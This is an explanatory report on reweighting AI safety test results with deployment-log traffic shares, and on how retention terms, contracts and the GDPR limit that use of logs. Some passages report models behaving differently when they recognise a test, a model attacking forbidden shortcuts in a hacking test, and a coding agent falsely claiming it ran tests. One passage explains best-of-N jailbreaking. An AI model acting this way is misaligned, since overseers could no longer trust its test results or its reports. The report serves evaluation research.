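# Privacy limits on using deployment logs to correct AI safety test results

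## Why safety test results need real traffic, and how the correction works

Companies that build large language models, such as OpenAI, test each new model for unsafe behaviour before they release it. A tester sends the model a set of prompts and calculates the failure rate, which is the share of responses that contain a specified failure, such as abusive text, instructions for a crime or a false report that some code ran correctly. This rate is usually a poor estimate of how often the model will fail in public use, because testers mostly choose prompts that few people send.

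A developer can correct a safety test result using its deployment log, the stored record of prompts, responses and tool calls from real use of a model. A tool call is the model's request to run a program, search the web or change a file. The log contains the actual mix of homework questions, contract drafts and debugging sessions. It also contains people's medical worries and their employers' source code, so contracts, consent rules and data protection law prevent the developer from using much of it. How much these limits hinder the correction depends on what it needs from the log, and one version needs little.

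### What a safety test counts

In a typical test, each trial is one prompt and one response, and an AI model called a grader decides whether the response contains a given failure. The nearest equivalent in real use is a turn, meaning one user message and the reply to it. Rates differ depending on whether they are calculated per turn, per conversation or per user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) puts possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07% of the users active in a given week, but at 0.01% of messages.

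Testers have good reasons to pick hard prompts. If two models both pass everything, the test cannot show which is safer, and engineers have no failures to study. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes tests built around cases that the company's existing models handled badly. OpenAI built these tests after scores on its older ones had become too high to show progress. It warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic, and gives similar warnings about its tests for under-18 safety and deception in coding.

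Failure rates can be far higher on safety tests than in real traffic. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 produced disallowed output 17.8% of the time on hard prompts about harassment. On conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of turns would break the harassment policy, before any safeguards outside the model. The first figure is about 320 times the second. OpenAI calls the method behind the lower figure experimental, but only a very large error could close the gap.

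The ratio varies a lot, so dividing every test rate by 320 would not work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, lists both rates for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. The production rates come from the part of ChatGPT traffic that the researchers could use.

| Type of failure | Hard prompts failed | Production failures per 100,000 turns | Hard-prompt rate ÷ production rate |
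|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

On the hard prompts, violence looks like a much bigger problem than disallowed sexual content, but sexual content was eight times as common as violence in production. Extremism also appeared in production, even though every model had a perfect score for it on the hard prompts. Hard-prompt scores don't reliably show whether a new model will do better or worse than the last one, either. In 13 cases, a production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one GPT-5 model to the next, and the hard-prompt scores moved in the same direction in seven of them. Three of the six misses were for extremism, where the scores couldn't show a change because they were all perfect.

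The underlying problem is distribution shift, a difference between the mix of prompts in the test and the mix in real use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measured it by comparing two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The test prompts had an average word-based similarity score of 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the test sets resemble what real attackers type.

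### Reweighting by share of traffic

The correction starts by dividing traffic into strata. A stratum is one category of use, such as agentic coding, in which the model works through a programming task by itself with tools. Each stratum has its own share of real traffic and its own failure rate, and the overall rate is the sum of the products:

R = Σ wₛ rₛ

Here wₛ is the share of real turns in stratum s, rₛ is the failure rate within that stratum, and the shares add up to 1. Reweighting takes rₛ from the test and wₛ from real traffic.

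In a hypothetical test of 10,000 prompts, with 2,500 in each of four strata, the model fails on 76 prompts, for an average failure rate of 0.76%.

| Stratum | Failures in 2,500 prompts | Failure rate on the test | Share of real turns | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 1 | 0.04% | 70% | 0.028% |
| Professional advice | 5 | 0.20% | 20% | 0.040% |
| Agentic coding | 20 | 0.80% | 9% | 0.072% |
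| Personal crisis | 50 | 2.00% | 1% | 0.020% |
| Total | 76 | 0.76% | 100% | 0.16% |

The corrected rate is 0.16% of turns, a bit over a fifth of the test average. The correction also changes where the trouble lies. Personal crisis supplied two thirds of the failures on the test but accounts for an eighth of the failures in use, while agentic coding accounts for nearly half. (An engineer might still work on the crisis failures first, since one of those can do far more harm than a botched file edit. A failure rate counts failures and is silent about how bad they are.)

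The result depends on the deployment as much as on the model. If a second company sold the same model purely as a coding agent, the same test would give a rate of 0.8%.

### What has to hold inside each stratum

If the true failure rate in every stratum is known, the formula is just arithmetic. Before release, a developer has only test failure rates, and substituting them is valid only if the model fails on test prompts as often as on real ones within each stratum.

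This is a strong assumption, and the correction doesn't work without it or something similar. Kaur gives an extreme example in which all of a model's failures come from one kind of request, which makes up almost none of the test and almost all of real use. The test will probably find no failures, but the model will fail nearly every time in real use. So without an assumption linking test prompts to real ones, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

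Milder violations matter too. Suppose the coding prompts in the example were unusually harsh, and real coding requests fail at 0.2% instead of the 0.8% found in the test. The overall rate then drops from 0.16% to about 0.11%. Or suppose the everyday prompts were too tidy, and real everyday chat, with its typos and long digressions, fails at 0.2% instead of 0.04%. The overall rate is then 0.27%. Neither error would show up in the test results or the traffic shares.

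Correcting test results for how rarely a topic comes up in real traffic doesn't correct for how hard the test prompts on that topic are. In its 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 behaved as desired 91% of the time, according to the company's automated graders. Multiplying 0.05% by the remaining 9% gives about 4.5 bad responses per 100,000 messages. But OpenAI had selected the test conversations because they were likely to draw out bad responses, so this estimate is probably too high.

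Test results may also err in the other direction, because models can often tell a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each group of conventional tests and 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT traffic. Spotting a test when asked doesn't mean a model behaves differently in one, but the researchers also found the model reasoning about how it was being graded or overseen in 62% of samples from tests for scheming, compared with 0.12% in production. If a model is more careful when it thinks someone is checking, the test rates will be too low, possibly in every stratum, and better estimates of each stratum's share of traffic won't correct them.

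Finer strata partly solve this problem. "Agentic coding" includes both a student's practice script and a change to a live payments database, and a tester who separates the two needs to assume less about each. But each stratum then has fewer prompts, an average of 250 if a test of 10,000 is split into forty strata. The developer also needs traffic shares for much smaller categories, which privacy rules are most likely to suppress.

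### How precise the corrected rate is

Before the correction every prompt in the example counts equally. Afterwards an everyday prompt carries a weight of 2.8 (70% of traffic divided by 25% of the test) and a crisis prompt carries 0.04. Survey statisticians measure the cost of such unequal weights with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

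n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 10,000² / 21,528 ≈ 4,645

If failures were equally common in all four strata, the reweighted test of 10,000 prompts would be about as precise as a test of 4,645 prompts drawn at random from real traffic.

That rule of thumb is too pessimistic here. Failures are more common in some strata than others, and the test included extra prompts from the strata that fail most, where extra prompts help. Calculating the error stratum by stratum gives a standard error of about 0.037 percentage points, roughly what 10,000 random turns would give. But the relative standard error has roughly doubled, from 11% of the test average to 23% of the corrected rate. Most of this uncertainty comes from everyday chat, which makes up 70% of the traffic but had only one observed failure in the test. With three failures there, which could easily happen by chance, the corrected rate would be 0.22%.

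Oversampling rare, risky strata is still a sensible design. A random sample of 10,000 turns would contain about 100 turns from people in crisis, with perhaps two failures among them, too few to learn much about that stratum. For very rare failures, Williams and colleagues likewise suggest skewing the sample so that failures are more likely, then correcting for the skew. They add that this would not catch failures that depend on new abilities that old prompts don't bring out.

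A stratum often has no failures, which gives an estimated failure rate of zero. That estimate isn't credible, so an upper bound is more useful. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is called the rule of three. For one stratum of 2,500 prompts with no failures, the bound is 0.12%. For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, Kaur gives a bound of 0.57%, and also calculates that a model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would have no failures on those prompts 59% of the time.

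Reweighting also loosens the bound. Suppose none of the 10,000 prompts in the example produced a failure. The bound is 0.03% for the test's own mix of prompts. In real traffic, any remaining failures could all be in everyday chat, where 2,500 prompts represent 70% of turns, so the bound rises to 70% of 0.12%, or 0.084%.

This rule assumes that the prompts are independent, but testers often write prompts as variations on a template, and a model that handles one variant safely will probably handle the others safely too. Kaur uses the standard adjustment, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 2,500 prompts provide about as much information as 735 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a first approximation.

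However large n is, the bound covers only the kind of prompt that the tester used. In a hacking test in the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI planted forbidden shortcuts near very difficult problems. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on these shortcuts 55.4% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that GPT-6 Astra would respect every limit on its authority in real settings.

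### Shares or conversations

Reweighting needs very little data from the deployment log, only four numbers in the example. The turns still have to be sorted into strata, but a program can do that and pass on only the counts, so the person evaluating the model never reads a conversation. OpenAI's figure of 0.05% for messages with suicidal indicators is one such share, and anyone can use it to weight a test without seeing the messages.

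The other way to use a log is deployment simulation, which means replaying the openings of logged conversations with a new model and counting failures in its replies. The developer must have kept the text and have the right to run it through another model, perhaps months after the user wrote it. Because the prompts are real, the evaluator no longer has to assume that invented prompts cause failures at the same rate as real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) still recommends purpose-built tests for severe but rare failures, since even a million replayed conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million.

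A developer that counts its traffic by category and then deletes the text can therefore keep reweighting new tests as long as the counts stay current, but it can't replay the deleted text. The counts may also be skewed if they cover only visible traffic, the part that the developer is allowed to analyse for evaluation. Suppose two thirds of the coding turns in the example come from business customers whose contracts keep their logs out of the count. Coding then appears to be about 3% of traffic instead of 9%, and the corrected rate is 0.12% instead of 0.16%.

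## Retention periods and contracts: which traffic a developer can keep

Whether a developer can use a turn to measure failures depends largely on how the user reached the model. A student using the free ChatGPT app, a law firm with a company subscription and a bank whose software calls the model directly might all send the same prompt, but under different terms. Those terms determine how long the developer keeps the text, what it may do with the text and sometimes which employees may read it.

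The consumer rows below draw on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Data controls in ChatGPT*, and on *How long do you store my data?* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The business rows draw on OpenAI's terms for its API, through which a customer's software sends prompts to a model, and on Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. The last column is an interpretation, since few of the terms mention evaluation.

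| Access | OpenAI | Anthropic | Do the stated purposes cover safety evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer plan, model improvement on | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; training allowed | Same for the saved chat; up to 5 years for de-identified data in training pipelines | Yes |
| Consumer plan, model improvement off | Same storage; no training on new chats | Same storage; no future training on old or new chats | Unclear |
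| Temporary or incognito chat | Up to 30 days, for safety; no use to improve models | No use to improve Claude | Probably not |
| Business plan | Until deletion or the end of the workspace's retention period; no training by default | Until deletion or the end of a period the customer sets | Clearly only if the contract allows it |
| Standard API | Up to 30 days, to enforce policies and reduce harmful use; no training or improvement without opt-in | Up to 30 days | Mostly not, unless the contract allows it |
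| API with zero data retention (ZDR) | Nothing after processing, with exceptions | Nothing after processing, but by default not offered for the most capable models | No text to evaluate |

Anthropic keeps some conversations much longer. When its automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. It keeps data attached to feedback, such as a thumbs-down, for five years. If a user rates a reply, OpenAI can train on the whole conversation, even if the user has turned model improvement off.

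The conversations that remain are a poor sample of ordinary use. Rated conversations can reveal a new kind of failure, but people mostly rate replies they found very good or very bad, so the failure rate among them doesn't match the rate in ordinary use. Flagged conversations contain only what the classifiers of the time recognised, mainly misuse by users. A model that falsely reports passing tests would probably not trigger those classifiers.

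### Text that a developer stores but may not evaluate

A developer can store text without having permission to use it. A court order in a dispute with The New York Times forced OpenAI to retain more user data than before, but OpenAI told customers that the order did not change its policies on training. Its researchers gained no new right to use the additional data.

Most published promises concern training, which changes the model. Replaying a chat to evaluate the model doesn't change it, so a promise not to train on the chat doesn't obviously forbid the replay. But developers evaluate models partly to fix them, and a promise not to use a chat to "improve" models is harder to reconcile with a replay if engineers act on the results.

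None of this is a problem for chats from consumers who leave model improvement on. For those who turn it off, the terms don't clearly settle whether a developer can use their chats. OpenAI labels the switch "Improve the model for everyone", but the help text describes only training. Anthropic reserves a right to de-identify personal data for research or statistical purposes, which arguably covers calculating a failure rate. Users who have refused might still be surprised that a new model was answering their old questions, so a cautious developer would treat these chats as unavailable.

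The companies also differ in how they treat users who later opt out of training. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out applies to new conversations. Anthropic also stops using old ones, except in training runs already under way and models already trained. If Anthropic applied the same rule to evaluation, each opt-out would also remove that user's earlier conversations from the data available for evaluation.

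Temporary chats are a harder case. OpenAI may keep a copy for safety purposes, which seem to include measuring a failure rate, but it also promises not to use these chats to improve its models. An earlier version of the help text, OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*, allowed review "only to monitor for abuse", which does not cover checking how often the model gives bad medical advice.

Similar wording governs OpenAI's API. The company keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs, to enforce its usage policies and reduce harmful uses of AI. Counting how often users extract instructions for a crime fits that purpose fairly well, but counting how often the model botches an innocent user's file edit doesn't. OpenAI's promise not to use API data to train or improve models makes the second count even harder to justify. So the company might be able to use the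 same 30 days of text to estimate one type of failure but not another.

Business subscriptions hold much more history, though the customer controls it. Anthropic keeps this data indefinitely by default, according to its *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. It may anonymise an organisation's data for research or statistics if the contract permits. An evaluator would then have data only from customers who agreed to that clause, and hospitals and law firms are probably less likely to agree than software companies.

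### What zero data retention covers

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that under zero data retention (ZDR), the company does not keep an eligible API customer's prompts or responses after processing a request, and its staff can't review them. Automated checks still examine each request as it arrives, but the developer has no stored prompts or responses to replay later.

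The law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so if a classifier flags an uploaded image, the company keeps the image for manual review even under ZDR.

Under OpenAI's API terms, some features need storage to work, including those for saved conversations, agents and large batches of requests, and they may store content even when the customer has ZDR. A less strict option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps nearly all customer content out of the abuse logs but lets the customer keep using these features. OpenAI then stores the text on its servers to run the customer's product.

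OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models, after giving written notice. It may then keep their content in encrypted logs, which its employees can't read unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep and read the content its classifiers flag. Neither arrangement gives an evaluator a random sample of readable conversations.

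These controls affect some regions more than others. A customer that wants OpenAI to store its data in Japan, Britain or any other region outside the United States must get approval for ZDR or a similar control. The logs that OpenAI can read therefore underrepresent businesses that insist on local storage. If a model handled Japanese contract law badly, the failure could be common among those businesses but rare in the logs OpenAI can read.

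### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its most capable models. On 9 June it released Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners and Claude Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards, for general use. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required 30-day retention of all prompts and outputs for both models on every platform. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their chats. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that the rule overrode business customers' existing ZDR agreements, with no opt-out. These customers could keep ZDR only by staying with older models.

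Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are invisible in a single request. Its main example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one works. Suppose each variation has a 0.5% chance of success, independently of the others. After 300 attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.005)³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

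A failure rate of 0.5% per turn can thus mean a failure rate of 78% per determined attacker. A developer can estimate the second rate from real traffic only if its logs link each user's requests, which ZDR prevents. The company also cited espionage and data extortion as misuse that is visible only across many requests.

Anthropic also promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it "for any non-safety-related purpose", as quoted in a forum thread started by lebovic, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. Under the June rules, employees could read a conversation only if the customer asked in writing or Anthropic's systems had flagged potential serious harm. The few approved reviewers used tools that blocked copying and downloading, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access.

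Safety evaluation fits this purpose better than it fits OpenAI's API terms, since measuring how often a model does something dangerous is safety-related. The wording has also become broader. In June, Anthropic kept the data "for trust and safety purposes", a phrase that usually refers to policing users. In the current text, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the data supports the company's "safety work". But neither version mentions replaying conversations with a new model, and the limits on human access remain. Those limits would prevent a researcher from reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, though an automated grader that returned only totals might be compatible with both the limits and the purpose.

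Customers objected quickly. On 10 June Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. It was worried about customer data and confidential information. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* adds that flagged material could be kept for two years and that a rival might gain access to it during an investigation. In the forum thread, one commenter pointed out that 30 days was a minimum and that a coding agent's traffic can include a company's entire codebase.

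Other customers were less concerned about their data being stored than about who would review it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, many of these firms operate under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug safety reports. Their own staff are already cleared to review this material, but Anthropic's staff are not.

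In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but called the rule essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI did not adopt such a rule. On 19 August it criticised retention requirements as incompatible with many organisations' security obligations and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across requests without showing OpenAI staff the text.

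OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, agreed with Anthropic that risks often emerge only over several interactions. She gave reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. The two companies disagreed about who should hold the text. By late August, Anthropic was planning to let business customers keep the required data in their own cloud storage, according to a Reuters report cited in Popular AI's *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (2026). Anthropic confirmed the plan on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) and gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable models in the meantime.

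The rule and its exceptions complicate comparisons between models. If a bank has a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, the developer keeps no text from the bank's use of Claude Opus, an older model, but keeps text from its use of Fable 5 on standard terms for at least 30 days. An evaluator who compared failure rates in the two logs would be comparing different sets of customers, because only the Fable log would include the bank's work, and some of the difference in rates would come from that.

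### Text that a cloud company holds

Many businesses use Claude through a cloud company rather than through Anthropic. The 30-day rule applies there too, but Anthropic does not necessarily receive the text. AWS's *Data retention* gives the terms for Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon's cloud division sells access to other companies' models. For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Amazon keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Its staff may review them, but it does not share them with Anthropic. For an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8, Amazon keeps nothing, whatever setting the customer chooses.

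Under Anthropic's current rule, retained data from Google Cloud's service also stays in Google's cloud. For Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product, Anthropic handles the data itself under the same controls as for its own API. So two customers could use the same model on Amazon's cloud, and Anthropic would hold only one customer's text. To include Bedrock conversations in a deployment simulation, Anthropic would need Amazon or the customer to run the replay.

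### How much traffic is out of reach

There is no public figure for the share of OpenAI's or Anthropic's traffic that runs under ZDR, or under business terms more broadly. The nearest evidence is a description of the more than 100 companies that advised Anthropic on its system for customer-held logs. According to Help Net Security, they were a self-selected group of large buyers that included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. This suggests that finance is well represented in hidden traffic, but we can't tell from it how many turns these companies generate.

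Developers are better placed than outsiders to measure how much of their traffic comes from customers with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's terms distinguish customer content from system data, which includes usage statistics and billing records, so the company can count the requests its ZDR customers send. It could publish that number without revealing anyone's prompts. Readers of a safety report could then tell whether a failure rate measured on visible traffic describes nearly all use or only half of it.

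### What a 30-day window does to estimates

If the terms allow a grader to check the conversations, a developer can save failure totals as well as traffic shares before it deletes each month's text. Suppose one stratum contains 20,000 turns a month and the grader finds no failures. By the rule of three, one month gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/20,000, or 0.015%. Twelve such months would lower the bound to about 0.00125%.

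This would require the model, its users and the grader to stay the same for a year, but the model will change. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5 from 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 from 31 August and Fable 5.2 from 9 November, so the first two went 83 and 70 days before a successor arrived. Saved totals describe the model that produced them. A developer could replay all twelve months with the newest model if it had kept a year of text, but only the latest month if it had a 30-day window.

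A single month may also be unrepresentative. For example, homework questions might make up 20% of turns during term and 5% in summer. If the model fails on 0.5% of them and 0.1% of all other turns, its overall failure rate is 0.18% in term and 0.12% in summer. A developer that replays July conversations to prepare a September release would underestimate the term-time rate by a third. It could correct the estimate with last autumn's traffic shares, but only if it had counted homework questions separately at the time.

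Deletion matters most when someone discovers a new kind of failure. Suppose that in October a customer notices a coding agent claiming to have run tests that it never ran. The developer writes a grader for this and finds the problem in 0.3% of the past month's coding turns. The developer can't tell whether the problem began with the June release or with a change in September, because nobody was counting these false claims and the earlier text is gone. Running the June model on October's prompts would show whether that model had the same fault, but not how many people the fault affected over the summer, when they may have been asking for different things.

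Replacing a grader causes a milder version of this problem. The developer can run the old and new graders on the month of text it still has. If the old one finds 40 failures per 100,000 turns and the new one finds 60, the developer can multiply its older totals by 1.5. This works only if the old grader missed the same proportion of failures in earlier months.

Saved consumer chats go back much further, which makes them useful for studying long-term trends, but users probably delete conversations about illness, sex or money more often than requests for recipes. Suppose 1% of a month's chats were from people in crisis, and users later deleted half of those and a tenth of the rest. The crisis share of the surviving chats would be about 0.56%. OpenAI exempts from deletion chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account, which would reduce this error if the company uses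 those copies. A developer can avoid the error by calculating each month's shares while the month is still recent.

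## Data protection law and consent

The law may prohibit a developer from analysing a chat even if the developer's own terms allow it. The law with the widest reach is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to any company that offers services to people in the EU. It covers personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Storing, copying, analysing and deleting this data are all forms of processing, and a company needs a legal justification for each.

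Suppose a developer wants to run the previous month's consumer chats from EU users through a new model, have a grader label the replies, and keep only the number of failures. The chats are linked to user accounts, so they are personal data. The new replies may also be personal data, since they often repeat what the user wrote, and so may a grader's label such as "bad advice to a suicidal user". Because the developer decides why and how the data is processed, it is the controller, the party with the main duties under the GDPR.

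### A lawful basis for the replay

A controller needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6 of the GDPR to process personal data. The developer can't easily argue that replaying a user's logged conversation is necessary for its contract with that user. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice limited that basis to processing that is objectively indispensable to the service, and a chatbot can answer a question without the developer replaying it later. The realistic options are consent and legitimate interests.

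Consent must be a free, specific and informed choice, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. In *Planet49* (2019) the Court held that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. A model-improvement switch that is on by default therefore offers an opt-out rather than recording consent. The company relies on another lawful basis and stops if the user objects. If a user consents and later withdraws, the earlier processing remains lawful, so the developer can keep a failure count it has already made.

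Consent also covers only the person who gives it. A user who asks for advice about a sister's eating disorder can't consent on the sister's behalf. Chats often mention relatives, colleagues and patients, so a developer that replays only consenting users' chats still needs another legal basis for processing data about the other people mentioned.

The legal basis for using deployment logs this way would normally be legitimate interests, which has three conditions. The developer needs a lawful and real interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Finding a model's failures before release easily meets the first condition. To show necessity, the developer has to explain why invented prompts won't do, and the gap between test and production rates is good evidence that they won't.

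The balance is the disputed part, because it depends on what users reasonably expect. In the Meta case, the Court accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could justify Meta's large-scale combination of users' data without their consent. A replay that produces only a count affects users much less than an advertising profile does, but people tell chatbots things they would not post on Facebook. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, accepted that legitimate interests can support developing and running AI models, but left the balance to be decided case by case.

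A developer can strengthen its case by how it designs the replay. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) count immediate anonymisation and deletion of the originals in the developer's favour. Under Article 21, users can also object for reasons related to their own situation, and the developer must then stop processing their data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. An opt-out switch is more generous because users don't have to give a reason.

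### A new purpose for an old chat

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a company that collects data for one purpose can't reuse it for an incompatible one. If the privacy notice listed model evaluation when the user wrote the message, replaying the message to evaluate a model isn't a new purpose. If the notice mentioned only providing the service and preventing abuse, the developer has to assess whether the two purposes are compatible. Article 6(4) lists the factors to consider, including the link between the purposes, the context, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for people and the safeguards. The consequences for people favor allowing the replay, but the sensitivity of the data weighs against it.

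Data protection law treats research and statistics more leniently. In a factsheet on its draft research guidelines, the EDPB (2026) explains that reuse for scientific research is presumed compatible with the original purpose, though the company still needs a valid legal basis and safeguards. According to Pearl Cohen's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research* (2026), the legal basis for the original processing must also suit the research. The presumption therefore removes the compatibility test but does not change the arguments about consent and legitimate interests.

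It is unsettled whether a failure count qualifies as scientific research. The draft lists six factors, and a company whose project doesn't meet all of them must justify calling it research. Stephenson Harwood's *The European Data Protection Board releases new guidelines* reports that profit-making research can qualify but internal analytics purely for marketing cannot. According to Cuatrecasas' *Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research*, the presumption ends if a project shifts towards commercial uses. Williams and colleagues published the methods and results of their deployment simulation study, so it has a better claim to be research than a routine check before each product release.

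Statistical purposes may fit better. Article 5 gives them the same presumption, and recital 162 describes them as processing that produces aggregate data that nobody uses for decisions about a particular person. A failure rate meets that description. In 2013, under the GDPR's predecessor, the regulators accepted that commercial analytics could count as statistics, but no court has settled whether a developer's internal failure count does. The developer would also have to keep the replay separate from enforcement, because banning a user over something the grader found would mean using the data for a decision about that person.

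### How much data, and for how long

Data minimisation means using no more personal data than the purpose needs, and statistics can give a number for that. Suppose the developer expects 50 failures per 100,000 turns and wants a 95% margin of error of about 20% of the rate. It needs to see about (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 failures, and therefore to replay about

96 / 0.0005 = 192,000 turns

If there were a billion turns in September, the developer would struggle to justify replaying all of them for this estimate. But for a failure that happens once per million turns, the same precision requires 96 million turns. Data minimisation therefore does little to limit the search for rare failures, although replaying that many chats makes it harder for the developer to pass the balancing test for legitimate interests.

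The GDPR sets no fixed storage period. A company must delete personal data, or make it anonymous, once it no longer needs the data for its purpose, but it can keep data longer for research or statistics if it has suitable safeguards. Many providers chose the 30-day period in their terms themselves. A developer could argue for keeping a small, well-protected sample of chats for a year to compare successive models.

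If a user deletes a chat or successfully objects to its use, the developer generally has to remove it from that sample, along with any replayed reply or grader label that could identify the user. The developer can keep the total number of failures. Article 17 makes an exception where erasure would make research or statistics impossible or seriously impair them, but removing one chat out of 192,000 would not have that effect.

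### Health and other sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and a few other subjects unless one of its exceptions applies. Legitimate interests is not one of those exceptions. The Court of Justice has read the prohibition broadly. In 2022 it held that the prohibition covers data from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact, and in the Meta case it held that a company must treat a mixed dataset as sensitive if it can't separate the sensitive data from the rest. A month of chats will include health data, so on a strict reading the developer needs an exception for all of the month's chats.

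Explicit consent is one exception, but it doesn't cover the sister with the eating disorder. Another exception covers research and statistics, but only under a specific EU or national law. Germany's law allows processing without consent if the company's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. The same replay could therefore be lawful in one EU country and unlawful in another. The EDPB's draft guidelines on research don't resolve this, because they leave aside the specific rules on health, genetic and biometric data, according to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026).

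Some courts are more lenient. In May 2025 an appeal court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on its users' public posts. It reasoned that the prohibition takes effect for people mentioned in others' posts only once they ask for removal. The court ruled in urgent proceedings about public posts, and private chats are a harder case.

A developer could try to filter out sensitive chats before the replay, but the filter would still have to process them. A good filter would also remove most of the personal-crisis stratum.

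### Why a business customer's data is different

When a bank builds a customer service tool on a developer's API, the bank is normally the controller and the developer is its processor, a company that handles data on the controller's behalf. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor may use the data only on the controller's documented instructions. If it uses the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own lawful basis. Testing next year's model for all customers is the developer's own purpose, so it can't replay the bank's logs as a processor.

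If the bank agreed to the replay in its contract, it would be passing on its customers' data for a new purpose, so it would have to justify the disclosure and tell those customers about it. Alternatively, the bank could instruct the developer to measure how often the new model fails on the bank's own traffic. The developer would then still be a processor, and the bank would decide what happened to the results.

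The developer also can't claim that the data isn't personal on the grounds that it doesn't know who the bank's customers are. The EDPB's draft guidelines say that whether data is personal for a processor depends on whether the controller can identify the people in it. In their example, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The retailer can identify the customers, so the records are personal data for the agency too. Anonymising personal data is also processing, so the developer needs the bank's permission to do it. Contract clauses like Anthropic's on anonymised research and statistics matter for this reason.

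### When data stops being personal

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a developer that has turned a month of chats into anonymous statistics can keep and publish them without a time limit. The EDPB's draft sets three tests:

- No Record Isolation: the data contains no unique combination of details that relates to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record to other data about the same person.
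- No Inference: nobody can use the data to learn something about an identifiable person that could affect that person's rights or interests and that general knowledge would not reveal.

Data that passes all three tests is anonymous, but if it fails any of them it needs further analysis, because a record can be unique without revealing whose it is. The chance of identification need only be insignificant in practice, but a technique that can identify even one person in a large dataset makes the dataset personal data.

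The table applies these tests to three things a developer might keep after the replay. The verdicts are an interpretation, since the EDPB doesn't discuss chat logs in these terms.

| What the developer keeps | Isolation | Linkage | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats with names and account numbers removed | Fails, since almost every long chat is unique | Often fails, since a job, a town and an illness may match a public profile | Often fails |
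| Failure counts by topic, customer and week | May fail where a count is one | May fail for small customers | May fail if someone can subtract one table from another |
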